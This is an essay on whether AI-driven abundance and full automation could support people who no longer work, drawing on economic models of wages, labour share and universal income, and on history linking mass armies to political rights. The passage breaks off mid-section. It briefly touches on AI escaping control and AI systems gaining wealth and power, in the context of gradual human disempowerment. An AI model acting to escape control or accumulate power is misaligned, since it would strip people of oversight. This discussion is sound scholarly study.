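# Would AI-driven abundance support a stable society without work, and who would pay for it?

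## The question and the argument behind it

In a post-work society, most adults do not need a job to live and most do not have one. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics has made this old idea a current policy question. If machines do nearly all the work, output could grow many times over while wages, which most households live on, fall towards zero. People would then need another source of income. Economists, historians and the heads of AI companies disagree about who would provide it and whether those providers would keep supporting people who had nothing to offer in return.

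### The hopeful picture

The best-known version of the argument is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would rise four to eight times within a hundred years, which takes growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He warned of "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he expected it to be temporary. He thought humanity could come within sight of meeting its absolute needs for good, barring major wars and a large increase in population, although relative needs, such as the desire to feel superior to one's neighbours, might never be satisfied. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and their lasting problem would be what to do with their freedom.

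The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted would still be a job. He wanted people to keep some work mainly for their contentment, and he said almost nothing about how people would get an income if nobody wanted to buy their work. His forecast of growth has held up better than his forecast of leisure. Mason (2014), in *Keynes and our grandchildren*, put British output per head at somewhat under four times its 1930 level. Yet working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, as Robert Skidelsky points out in *Labor's Paradise Lost*, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains that followed.

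Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people could stop working even the fifteen hours. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labour as soon as possible, so they are hardly neutral, but they set out the optimistic case step by step. They first grant the pessimists' claim that wages may fall below subsistence, the minimum needed to sustain life. But people also live on investments, rents and government transfers, which could grow enormously. They consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative guess. If US tax revenue rose in step, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average. They compare humans in an automated world to Qatar's citizens, who receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, and machines to the migrants who make up about 94 per cent of its workforce.

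Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, presented a blunter version to a far larger audience. On 17 April 2026 he called for the federal government to send cheques to people whom AI had put out of work, providing a "universal HIGH INCOME". He said there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the money supply grew. The word "high" distinguishes his plan from a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone that in most trials covers only the bare minimum. SAN's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* describes a related plan from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who would distribute AI output instead of money. If a company produced 20 quintillion tokens (the units of text that a model handles) a year, 60 per cent would go to the ordinary market and everyone on Earth would share the rest, about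 a billion tokens each.

Musk repeated his forecast at the White House on 29 September 2026, telling reporters that robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better medical care than he has. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that one of them called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed.

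Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* rejects both Musk's prediction of joblessness and his proposed remedy. Machines have been taking over tasks for some three hundred years, and the number of jobs has kept rising. Even if AI surpassed people at everything, the magazine's writer expects people to keep a comparative advantage somewhere, if only because humans like dealing with humans. The article also argues that unconditional cash leads people to work less, so a generous cheque would cause the joblessness that worries Musk. This last point depends on the claim about jobs, since a cheque can only draw people away from work that exists and pays enough to live on. The evidence about jobs comes from earlier machines, or from the translation trade in 2023. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic,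 responds to the argument from comparative advantage. If AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, he argues, even tiny transaction costs could make it not worth trading with a human, and wages might be very low anyway.

### Who would pay, and why they would go on paying

If Musk is right that goods will be abundant, recipients could buy something with their cheques. It would still be unclear why a government would keep sending the cheques, or why the owners of the machines would accept the taxes, once the recipients produced nothing that either wanted.

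Barnett and colleagues answer that most families own some assets, and that in a vastly richer world a small holding might be enough to retire on. They also note that rich countries have raised public social spending from under 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. They infer that the wealthy could not prevent this, since a wealthy class able to coordinate against progressive income tax would have abolished it long ago.

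Social spending did rise, but the reason is unclear because throughout that century the same governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Spending would have risen whether rich societies grow more generous or look after the people they depend on. Much of the money goes to the elderly and the disabled, whose labour the state can do without, which favours generosity as the explanation. However, pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners. Barnett and colleagues also limit their own claim. They say people who own next to nothing when automation arrives might starve, and they call this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, likewise warn that people with little in savings could be unable to support themselves.

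Amodei argues that billionaires should support a well-designed tax out of self-interest, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This argument is good only as long as the public can threaten the rich.

### The argument in five premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that humans do. OpenAI defines it differently, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Drago and Laine, 2025, *The Intelligence Curse*). Neither definition requires machines that can do every physical job, but full automation does. It means that machines can do every task of economic or military value, including physical tasks, at least as well as humans.

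Capital means productive assets, such as factories, data centres, robots and software, and the financial claims on them. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, including land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Upkeep is what it takes to keep a person alive and reasonably comfortable.

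With those terms in hand, the case against relying on abundance runs as follows.

1. Machines could make humans economically redundant. A person is economically redundant when the wage that he or she could earn in the market is below the cost of subsistence. Such a person might still find work, just not work that would feed anybody. Barnett and colleagues accept that this may happen, and Reason's writer denies it.

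2. Machines could make humans militarily redundant, so that a government or group could fight, police and administer without the cooperation of many people. A population with no economic value still has some hold over its rulers while the rulers need soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

3. Much of the care that the powerful take of ordinary people rests on needing them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017), in a talk on *Homo Deus*, observed that even Hitler and Stalin built up health care and schooling, because they wanted strong armies and economies. The word "much" leaves room for conscience, law and affection, and people disagree about how much room.

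4. Without that need, support depends on the will of those who control the machines. These need not be a handful of billionaires. If voters firmly controlled the state and the state firmly controlled the machines, the will in question would be the voters' own, and they would have little to fear. Foreigners would have more. Harari thought the Swedes would be all right, but he put the hope that Washington would tax Google to support unemployed Bangladeshis on a level with belief in Santa Claus.

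5. Such will is not reliable over long periods or under competition. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 per cent chance that support ends for good. Over a seventy-year life, the chance that it ends at some point is then about one in two. (The 1 per cent is invented, and a programme may well grow safer as people get used to it.) Competition adds a separate pressure, because a state that spends heavily on upkeep has less left for computing power and weapons than a rival that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing humans to lose out, in the end, to those who go along with it.

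It follows that abundance alone does not secure human welfare, or even human survival. People might still do very well after full automation, but something besides the quantity of goods would have to explain it.

The argument needs both the premise about economic redundancy and the one about military redundancy, because people who kept either kind of usefulness would keep some power to harm the powerful or withhold a benefit from them. The argument probably depends most on the premise about care and need. An optimist can grant that people will become redundant and still deny that their usefulness was the reason anyone looked after them. Barnett and colleagues do roughly this for economic usefulness, but they don't discuss armies and police.

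### Three questions and four levels of outcome

Optimists and pessimists often argue about different things because "could we support everyone?" combines three questions: whether the economy could afford to support everyone, whether those who hold the resources would pay, and whether they and their successors would keep paying.

A country may be able to afford to support everyone even when wages are too low to live on. Take an invented country with ten million people and an output of $400 billion a year. Wages make up 60 per cent of output, or $24,000 a head. Upkeep costs $15,000 a head and bare subsistence $6,000. Machines then raise output tenfold, to $4 trillion, while the labour share drops to 1 per cent. Wages fall to $4,000 a head, which is below subsistence, but the cost of upkeep for the whole population falls from 37.5 per cent of output to less than 4 per cent.

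Whoever controls the machines and the state decides whether AI-driven abundance supports people who don't work. Suppose ten thousand families own nearly everything, and a levy of 5 per cent of output would give every resident $20,000 a year, comfortably more than the cost of living. If parliament passes the levy, everyone can live in reasonable comfort without working. Otherwise, people without capital fall below subsistence, even though the country is ten times richer than when they were growing up.

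If the levy passes and runs for twenty years, a new government might still repeal it, but support can also fail without a repeal. Demand from data centres and robot factories may push up the price of land and energy until upkeep costs $45,000, while the statutory payment is still $20,000. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which AI outcompetes humans for scarce resources and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy grows. People would go short even though upkeep for all would still take only about 11 per cent of output, which the country could afford as easily as most rich countries afford their welfare states today.

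How well people fare is also a matter of degree, with four levels. Survival means that most people stay alive, in whatever condition. Subsistence means that everyone reliably gets the minimum of food, shelter and medicine. Comfort is the standard of living that upkeep pays for. Influence means that people can still change the terms on which they live. At its best, the invented country provides comfort, but its residents each receive $20,000 out of an output of $400,000 a head, and they may have no say in how much they get.

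Drago and Laine's best case is similar. They describe a society like Norway but far richer, more unequal and more static, where everyone lives well but people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Kulveit and colleagues call such a condition relative disempowerment. They use "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which humans struggle to meet even basic needs, which they think could plausibly end in extinction.

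### No rogue machines required

None of the five premises involves an AI that turns on its makers. The argument holds even if every system obeys its owner perfectly, because the problem is what the owners have reason to do. Obedience might even make things worse, since human police can refuse an order and a perfectly obedient AI would not. Amodei considers the economic problem serious even after setting aside the danger of AI escaping control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, though they also consider futures in which AI systems hold wealth and power themselves. The title of an early forum essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, alludes to Adam Smith's remark that people owe their dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. After full automation, people without capital would have to rely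 on the kindness of those who own it.

### Where the argument comes from

The economic half of the argument grew out of the fear of technological unemployment, which has a poor record as a forecast. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in the 1960s, but by the time it reported in 1966 the American economy was near full employment and the worry had faded. The military half is more recent. The economist Noah Smith wrote in *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen* (2014) that "People Power" would become obsolete when robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry. Harari combined the two halves, saying that a class with no military or economic usefulness would have no political power either. James (2023) made a similar link between mass armies and mass politics. In 2025 Kulveit and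 colleagues developed the argument systematically as "gradual disempowerment", and Drago and Laine did so as "the intelligence curse". By January 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was saying much the same. He wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the population being necessary to the economy, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that leverage goes.

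## When humans are no longer needed as workers

The first premise is only about people becoming economically redundant, which need not follow from job losses, lower wages or a falling labour share. A bank clerk who loses her job to a computer program may find another at the same pay. Wages can fall while everyone stays in work. The labour share can fall while wages rise. For example, if a country's output grows from $100 billion to $200 billion and its wage bill from $60 billion to $80 billion, workers earn a third more, but their share of output drops from 60 to 40 per cent.

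Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, define redundancy as the point at which the machines that replace a worker cost less than human subsistence. In the strong form of their definition, machines can do every economically valuable task that cheaply. In the weak form, people keep some jobs that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply, but so few that competition for them drives the wage below subsistence. Their example is an economy that needs a worker to press the on-switch every morning, so human labour is still essential, but almost nobody can live on it. Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, retells a similar parable by the economist Wassily Leontief, in which production becomes so automated that one worker remains to flip the switch.

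### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $2, all costs included. No employer will pay a person more than that for the same work, so someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns at most $4,000. That is less than the person's upkeep of, say, $12,000. If bare subsistence costs $6,000, the person's wages don't cover even that, and the person is redundant.

Every job that a machine can do has a wage ceiling of this kind, which falls as machines get cheaper. For two centuries people escaped it by moving to work that machines could not do. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also agree with most economists that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed, so machines need not cause lasting unemployment. When labour is plentiful, wages fall until somebody finds a use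 for it. But once machines can do everything, new jobs will have a wage ceiling too, and a new job at $2 an hour does not protect a worker from redundancy.

The faster the cost of machines falls, the sooner the ceiling would reach subsistence. If the cost halves every two years, this would take 2 × log₂(*m*/*s*) years, where *m* is the present cost of replacing a worker in the most expensive use and *s* is the cost of subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of a replacement that costs $1 billion today and a subsistence cost of $1,000, which would require about twenty halvings, or forty years.

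The forty-year wait depends heavily on how quickly the cost of computing halves. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that annual growth in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. At 8 per cent, the cost halves about every nine years and the wait grows to about 180 years. Better algorithms shorten the wait. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. That is equivalent to halving the computing needed every seven or eight months, though nobody knows how long this can continue.

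The cost of living may fall as well. Robots that work for $2 an hour could also grow food and build houses, and $4,000 might then pay for a decent life. Korinek and Juelfs accept this, and say labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They think wages are likely to fall faster if machines keep getting better than humans at turning energy and raw materials into output.

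### Comparative advantage

Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that the cost of using a machine for one job includes what it could have earned in another, not just its running cost. Suppose computing power is so scarce that the hour of it needed to replace a tutor could earn $1,000 designing electrical equipment. A family would have to offer more than $1,000 to get the machine, so it would hire a human tutor who charges $50, even though the machine teaches better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on how good each party is at a task relative to the other things it could be doing, and by that measure everyone is best at something.

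However, a machine-hour that costs $2 to run cannot sell for $1,000 for long unless something stops investors from building more machines. Otherwise they will keep building until the price falls close to the cost, and the tutor is back under the ceiling. Smith accepts this. In a 2026 preface to his 2024 essay, he says he only ever claimed that good jobs for humans were possible, and that one thing that could preserve them is a limit on AI that does not also apply to humans. Computing power might be limited in this way, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. If the owners of AI can keep turning more energy into more computing power, they may bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel or food. Smith therefore wants laws to keep data centres from taking too much energy or land.

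This leaves the two sides closer together than the tone of the dispute suggests. Comparative advantage could keep wages high if chips are scarce and energy and land are plentiful, but it offers very little if chips are easy to multiply and land or energy is scarce, for reasons Korinek and Juelfs explain. The theory comes from international trade, where economists take each country's workers as given and study how best to use them, normally without considering whether a worker produces enough to cover the cost of keeping that worker alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* (undated) similarly argues that the principle doesn't guarantee as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that his model rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very capable AI.

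### Horses

Leontief compared workers to horses, whose role in farming first shrank and then disappeared with the introduction of tractors. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Their numbers fell even though horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things. The larger problem was that stables took up urban land and horses took up human time, and both became worth more in other uses. Feed mattered less, since by Smith's account calories were getting cheaper. People still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer of them.

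The comparison with horses works for wages, because it shows that a worker can be useful and still cost more than the work is worth. It fails for nearly everything else. Horses owned no property, so they had no savings or rent to live on when their work no longer covered their upkeep. They could not vote, so politicians could not lose office for neglecting them. Breeders also controlled their numbers. But many people could survive a collapse in their wages by living on what they own or what the state pays them, as long as both last.

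### How wages could rise while the labour share vanishes

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to wages in the long run. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work done by computer-controlled machinery. He assumes that computing power then grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers earn exactly what they add to output.

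Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production, logistics and policing are likely examples. A fixed number of people cannot keep up with an economy that grows forever, so machines eventually take over part of every bottleneck. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size without limiting growth, and people may keep doing some of it.

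Before AGI, workers and machines multiply each other's output. Afterwards they merely add to it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's result is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Y* is output, *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all the human workers, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. A person whose work would take 50 units to replicate earns 50 × *A*. This is the wage ceiling again, with every worker exactly at it.

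Labour's share of output is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Let *A* be 1 and *H* be 100. With 100 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units they receive 1 per cent, but total wages are 100 in both cases and nobody's pay has fallen. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), compares the workers to Italians. Non-Italians together earn far more than Italians do, but Italians are better paid than they would be if they were the only people in the world.

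Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the distant upper limit for machines at perhaps 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. On these rough figures, labour's share would not vanish when AGI arrived, because computing capacity would still have to grow many thousands of times over to match the human total. Labour's share would be effectively zero if machines reached the upper limit.

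Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, earning the old wage. A competitive economy already puts everyone to the most productive use, so the move could not raise total output. These workers must therefore have been adding at least the old wage to output where they were.

The argument depends on what the group takes into the zone. Restrepo says it breaks down if production needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. His result can be much more optimistic than the $2 ceiling because people in his basic model make everything from labour and computing power, so goods become cheap at least as fast as labour does. That model does not describe a tenant whose largest expense is rent. Restrepo replies that AI would help to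 expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land rents together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But although all workers own their labour, a great many own no land and would not receive those rents.

Restrepo's result partly supports Smith. Computing power never becomes worthless, so replacing a person always costs something. Smith also claims that the cost of diverting AI to humble work rises without limit as society gets richer, but Restrepo's model contradicts this. In the model's smooth transition, a unit of computing power becomes less valuable as more of it accumulates, until its value levels off. Wages level off too, unless AI also speeds up science and makes each unit more productive.

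### The race between automation and investment

The end state may matter less to people now alive than the decades before it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Because the tasks complement each other, adding machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but automation also pushes displaced workers into fewer tasks. Wages therefore depend on what *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) calls a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation gets too far ahead, the human-only tasks can't employ everyone. The remaining workers have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

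Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race, starting from a labour share of 66 per cent.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
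| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large burst, then a long tail of difficult tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat.

"Collapse" here means a fall in wages, not redundancy. The parameters that Korinek and Suh publish imply that the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and is 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two thirds. Someone who had earned $60,000 would be left with about $21,000, which is miserable next to an economy growing at 18 per cent but well above subsistence.

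The same parameters help reconcile this gloomy result with Restrepo's hopeful one. With no automation, the wage in Korinek and Suh's model is 0.50, the same as under full automation. Workers earn 1.40 at the start because machines already do many tasks and labor is scarce for the rest. Full automation removes that premium. Restrepo's comparison begins from an economy with no computing power, so his conclusion that AGI does not lower total wages is compatible with a steep fall from today's level. Thompson and colleagues object more generally that a gain from no automation to full automation does not imply a gain from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the owners of AI acquired overwhelming political power.

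Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that is in fixed supply and whose owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after twenty-five. In the very long run the wage falls to the return that savers demand on a machine, which is 0.14 on the same parameters. Automated research would counteract this by making both workers and machines more productive. The size of neither effect is well established, and their relative sizes probably determine whether workers face an unpleasant pay cut or redundancy.

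### Work that people want a human to do

Some services might keep their value because a human provides them. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and artists, and notes that Starbucks has been hiring more baristas after deciding that it had automated too much. He thinks labour's share of income may well shrink, but not to zero, because people want different things as they get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent are now, as employment moved to factories and then to services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changes in relative prices, explain over three quarters of such shifts.

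History is weaker evidence than it seems that people will insist on services from humans. When Americans began to spend more on restaurants and schools, only humans could cook and teach, so the figures show that richer people want more services but not whether they would have insisted on human ones. Imas and a co-author tested this more directly by asking people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a human and 21 per cent to that of one made by AI. This suggests that people care who made a picture, at least when they can show that nobody else has it, but it is weak evidence about services such as nursing.

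Korinek and Juelfs consider similar "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. They say these jobs would survive only if people could tell a human from a machine, still preferred the human even if the machine had a better record, and had enough income to pay. The last condition is harder to meet without work, because most people now get their income from wages.

In an essay for Forethought, Trammell uses a simple example to show that even a mild taste for human-made goods, such as live music, could keep the labour share high. He imagines a consumer who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but no more than 1 from human-made goods. With one unit of each kind available per person, human labour receives about 9 per cent of spending. With five units of machine-made goods it receives about half, and with ten units almost 99 per cent, because more machine-made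 goods are by then worth almost nothing to the consumer.

Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall towards zero. Minerals and natural beaches would stay scarce, as human performers would, and mining already makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while the wages of everyone in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent. Some buyers, such as armies and law firms, never have enough because they try to outspend their rivals. Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would turn down a dull film even if it were free, and many may turn down human entertainment too once machines provide something far better.

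The limit on time is easiest to see when few people have money. In the invented country where ten thousand families own nearly everything, those families could pay for the upkeep of all ten million residents by spending just under 4 per cent of output on human services. A tiny labour share would be enough, which supports Imas's argument, but each family would have to find work for a thousand people. The podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised a related problem with Imas and Trammell in June 2026. In his scenario, people would pay one another for services but spend part of every wage on machine-made goods, while the machines would buy nothing from people. The human economy would keep losing money to a machine economy that did not need it. Imas did not try to refute this, but said economists had been terrible at forecasting such things.

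The relational sector could delay redundancy for a long time, and popular performers or carers might never become redundant. It seems less likely to provide a living for everyone, unless wealth is widespread enough for ordinary people to be the customers. Imas says his picture fits rich countries best, and he is more worried about countries that depend on producing goods for richer ones.

### The evidence in 2026

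There is no sign in the overall employment figures that workers are becoming redundant. In the same interview, Imas told Patel that the prime-age employment rate, the share of people between 25 and 54 who have a job, was the highest ever apart from the peak around 2000. He compared this with the fears of David Ricardo, who two centuries ago correctly predicted that machines would take over the jobs of his day but did not foresee the new ones. Some economists think labour's share of income has fallen in recent decades, while others attribute the decline to changes in accounting.

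High employment now does not rule out workers becoming redundant later. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse. An economy heading for full automation could therefore look healthy for years, with much the same economic figures as one on the business-as-usual path.

Bad news about jobs would not prove that workers are redundant either. Korinek and Juelfs point out that real wages have stagnated or fallen in recent decades for large groups of less educated Americans, mostly because of automation. These people became poorer relative to everyone else, but they could still live on their pay. If firms hired fewer graduates, that would show that one route into work was closing, but not what those graduates could earn elsewhere. Even a wage collapse might reverse, as it does in the scenario with a single bout of automation. Surveys of how many firms use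 AI are weaker evidence still, because they count a firm that gives its staff an AI assistant the same way as a firm that replaces them with one.

Cost may also hold back automation long after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that humans would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The analysis dates from 2024 and covers only vision, so its findings may not hold for the general-purpose systems of 2026.

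A better test would compare the wages offered to people without special skills with local prices for housing, food and energy. For the relational sector, economists would also need to know how much more people spend on human services as they get richer and machine-made alternatives get cheaper. Imas says that economists don't have this data, and that the main American database of what workers do in their jobs is poor and rarely updated.

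## When humans are no longer needed as soldiers and police

People whose labour no longer earns a living may still matter to a government as soldiers, police officers or tax clerks. The second premise is that machines could take over these roles too, so governments would no longer need people to fight for them. Rulers with robot armies would probably still need some technicians, but a few hundred well-paid ones are much easier to keep loyal than half a million conscripts.

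Fighting foreign enemies, policing at home and running the administration require different machines. A missile can destroy a distant bridge, but it can't identify which tenant has stopped paying tax or clear a square without wrecking the shops around it. A state could therefore stop needing its people for foreign wars decades before it stopped needing them as police. Administrators might be replaced first, because most of their work is office work, which AGI could do without the robots needed to arrest people.

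Being needed as soldiers and police has given ordinary people two kinds of leverage. First, states that wanted millions of men to fight had to offer them something in return. Second, soldiers, police and officials can refuse to carry out an order, whatever the size of the army.

### Votes and taxes in exchange for service

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the standard measure for the idea that people gain rights in exchange for military service. This is the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in arms. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality, since rulers who depend on many armed commoners have to treat them better. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) cite his examples of rights spreading as armies grew, including China in the Warring States period. They also point to Athens, which widened citizenship in the sixth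 and fifth centuries BC when it needed more men for its infantry and navy.

They ask why an oligarchy would give away the vote when it could offer its soldiers money. They model a country in which a rich minority governs and conscripts the poor majority in wartime. Each soldier would rather not fight hard, and his superiors cannot fully see whether he does. If too few fight hard, the country loses and the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on. The rich would therefore like to promise the soldiers a share of the country's wealth. But once peace comes, the rich would be better off keeping the money, and the soldiers know it. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise credible when the promiser will later be free to break it.

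An example with invented figures shows when the rich would keep such a promise. Suppose the payments cost them $10 billion a year, a lost war would cost them $200 billion, and citizens who have been cheated once will not fight hard again. Just after a war, the chance of another within a year might be 20 per cent. Breaking the promise would then save the rich $10 billion but have an expected cost of $40 billion, so they keep paying. After a generation of peace, the chance may be 2 per cent and the expected cost $4 billion, so they stop. Giving citizens the vote solves this problem because, in the model, the rich cannot take it back. They promise it during the war and grant it soon afterwards, while they still fear the next one, and from then on the poor majority sets the taxes.

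In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the rich extend the vote only when defeat in war would harm them moderately. If defeat would be ruinous, the rich dare not break their word, so a promise of money is enough to get people to fight. If defeat would do them little harm, they offer nothing. The model is meant to explain why Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and the United States kept extending the vote.

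They also list countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after a major war, such as Austria in 1918, Germany in 1919 and Italy in 1946. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which were neutral in the First World War. Their citizens had not earned the vote by fighting, though their governments may have feared that they would need soldiers.

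Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the link more systematically in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using records from 1817 onwards. They left out every year in which all of a country's men could already vote. That left 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year, and 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime, and it had no such effect on votes for women.

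Ingesson and colleagues designed the test to distinguish whether governments granted the vote in exchange for military service or because they feared a revolt by armed men. If fear were the reason, conscription should also have led to other democratic reforms, such as ending a monarch's control over the choice of government, especially once the soldiers came home. They found no such link, so their evidence favours the exchange. But they had only 47 cases, and a cluster of reforms around one world war could affect the result. They also measured conscription and war a year before the reform, so a vote granted in the first year of peace could count as a wartime concession. The results therefore don't rule out Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, in which the rich usually make concessions just after the war.

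Governments also paid in money. Ingesson and colleagues recount that the first large public pension system in the United States supported Civil War veterans and their families, and that the G.I. Bill provided benefits for veterans of the Second World War. They summarise research by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who attribute the large twentieth-century rises in taxes on the rich to the two world wars, when governments taxed the rich more heavily to compensate for sending ordinary men to risk their lives.

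### The short age of the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) helped to show how unusual mass armies were. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, they collected figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their measure of mobilisation, the size of the armed forces divided by the population, is close to Andreski's ratio. In years of war, mobilisation averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent in each century from the seventeenth to the nineteenth and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth, with a peak of about 16 per cent.

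Onorato and colleagues credit the railway with making mass armies possible. Before trains, food was hard to transport, so armies mostly lived off the land they crossed, and Napoleon's troops had to move quickly or starve. Trains could carry enough food for millions of soldiers. The researchers find that after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, armies were on average about two million men larger and mobilisation was about two percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, mobilisation fell back to roughly its old level. They find no general jump after 1789, although many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms.

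The evidence on the rise of mass armies is stronger than the evidence on their decline. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are excluded. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same decades as cruise missiles and may have done as much to make mass armies pointless.

If mass armies won ordinary people their rights, those rights came from a stage in transport technology that lasted little more than a century and ended long before AI was useful in battle. Before the railway, some rulers relied heavily on foreign soldiers. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up half of the Dutch Republic's forces in the seventeenth century, and over four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. A government with enough money could hire men who had no claim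 on it beyond their pay. Robots would also let a government fight without relying on its own people, and unlike mercenaries, they would not mutiny over unpaid wages.

### Why welfare states outlived conscription

Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither country dismantled its welfare state, and neither did most of the other democracies that later ended conscription. This refutes the simplest version of the claim, that states look after people only as long as they need them as soldiers.

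A weaker version is still plausible, in which wars helped to create the programmes and other forces keep them going. A party that proposes to close hospitals, for example, faces opposition from both patients and staff. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, concessions outlast the danger of war because soldiers would not fight for anything the rich could cancel in peacetime.

If military need had kept taxes on the rich high, those taxes should have fallen once the need went away. The top rate of American federal income tax did fall, from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, but competition for mobile capital and a change in economic opinion could explain the cut just as well. Public spending on pensions and health care also kept growing.

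Ending conscription was also a much smaller change than replacing human soldiers and police with machines would be. Governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, and to staff their smaller armies and their police forces. Half a century without a draft shows that a welfare state can survive without a mass army while its people are useful in other ways, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if machines made people unnecessary in all of these roles at once.

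### The power to refuse

The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 shows how much a government can depend on people who are free to disobey it. On 19 August, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they were taking over, having confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so it formally commanded almost every armed man in the country.

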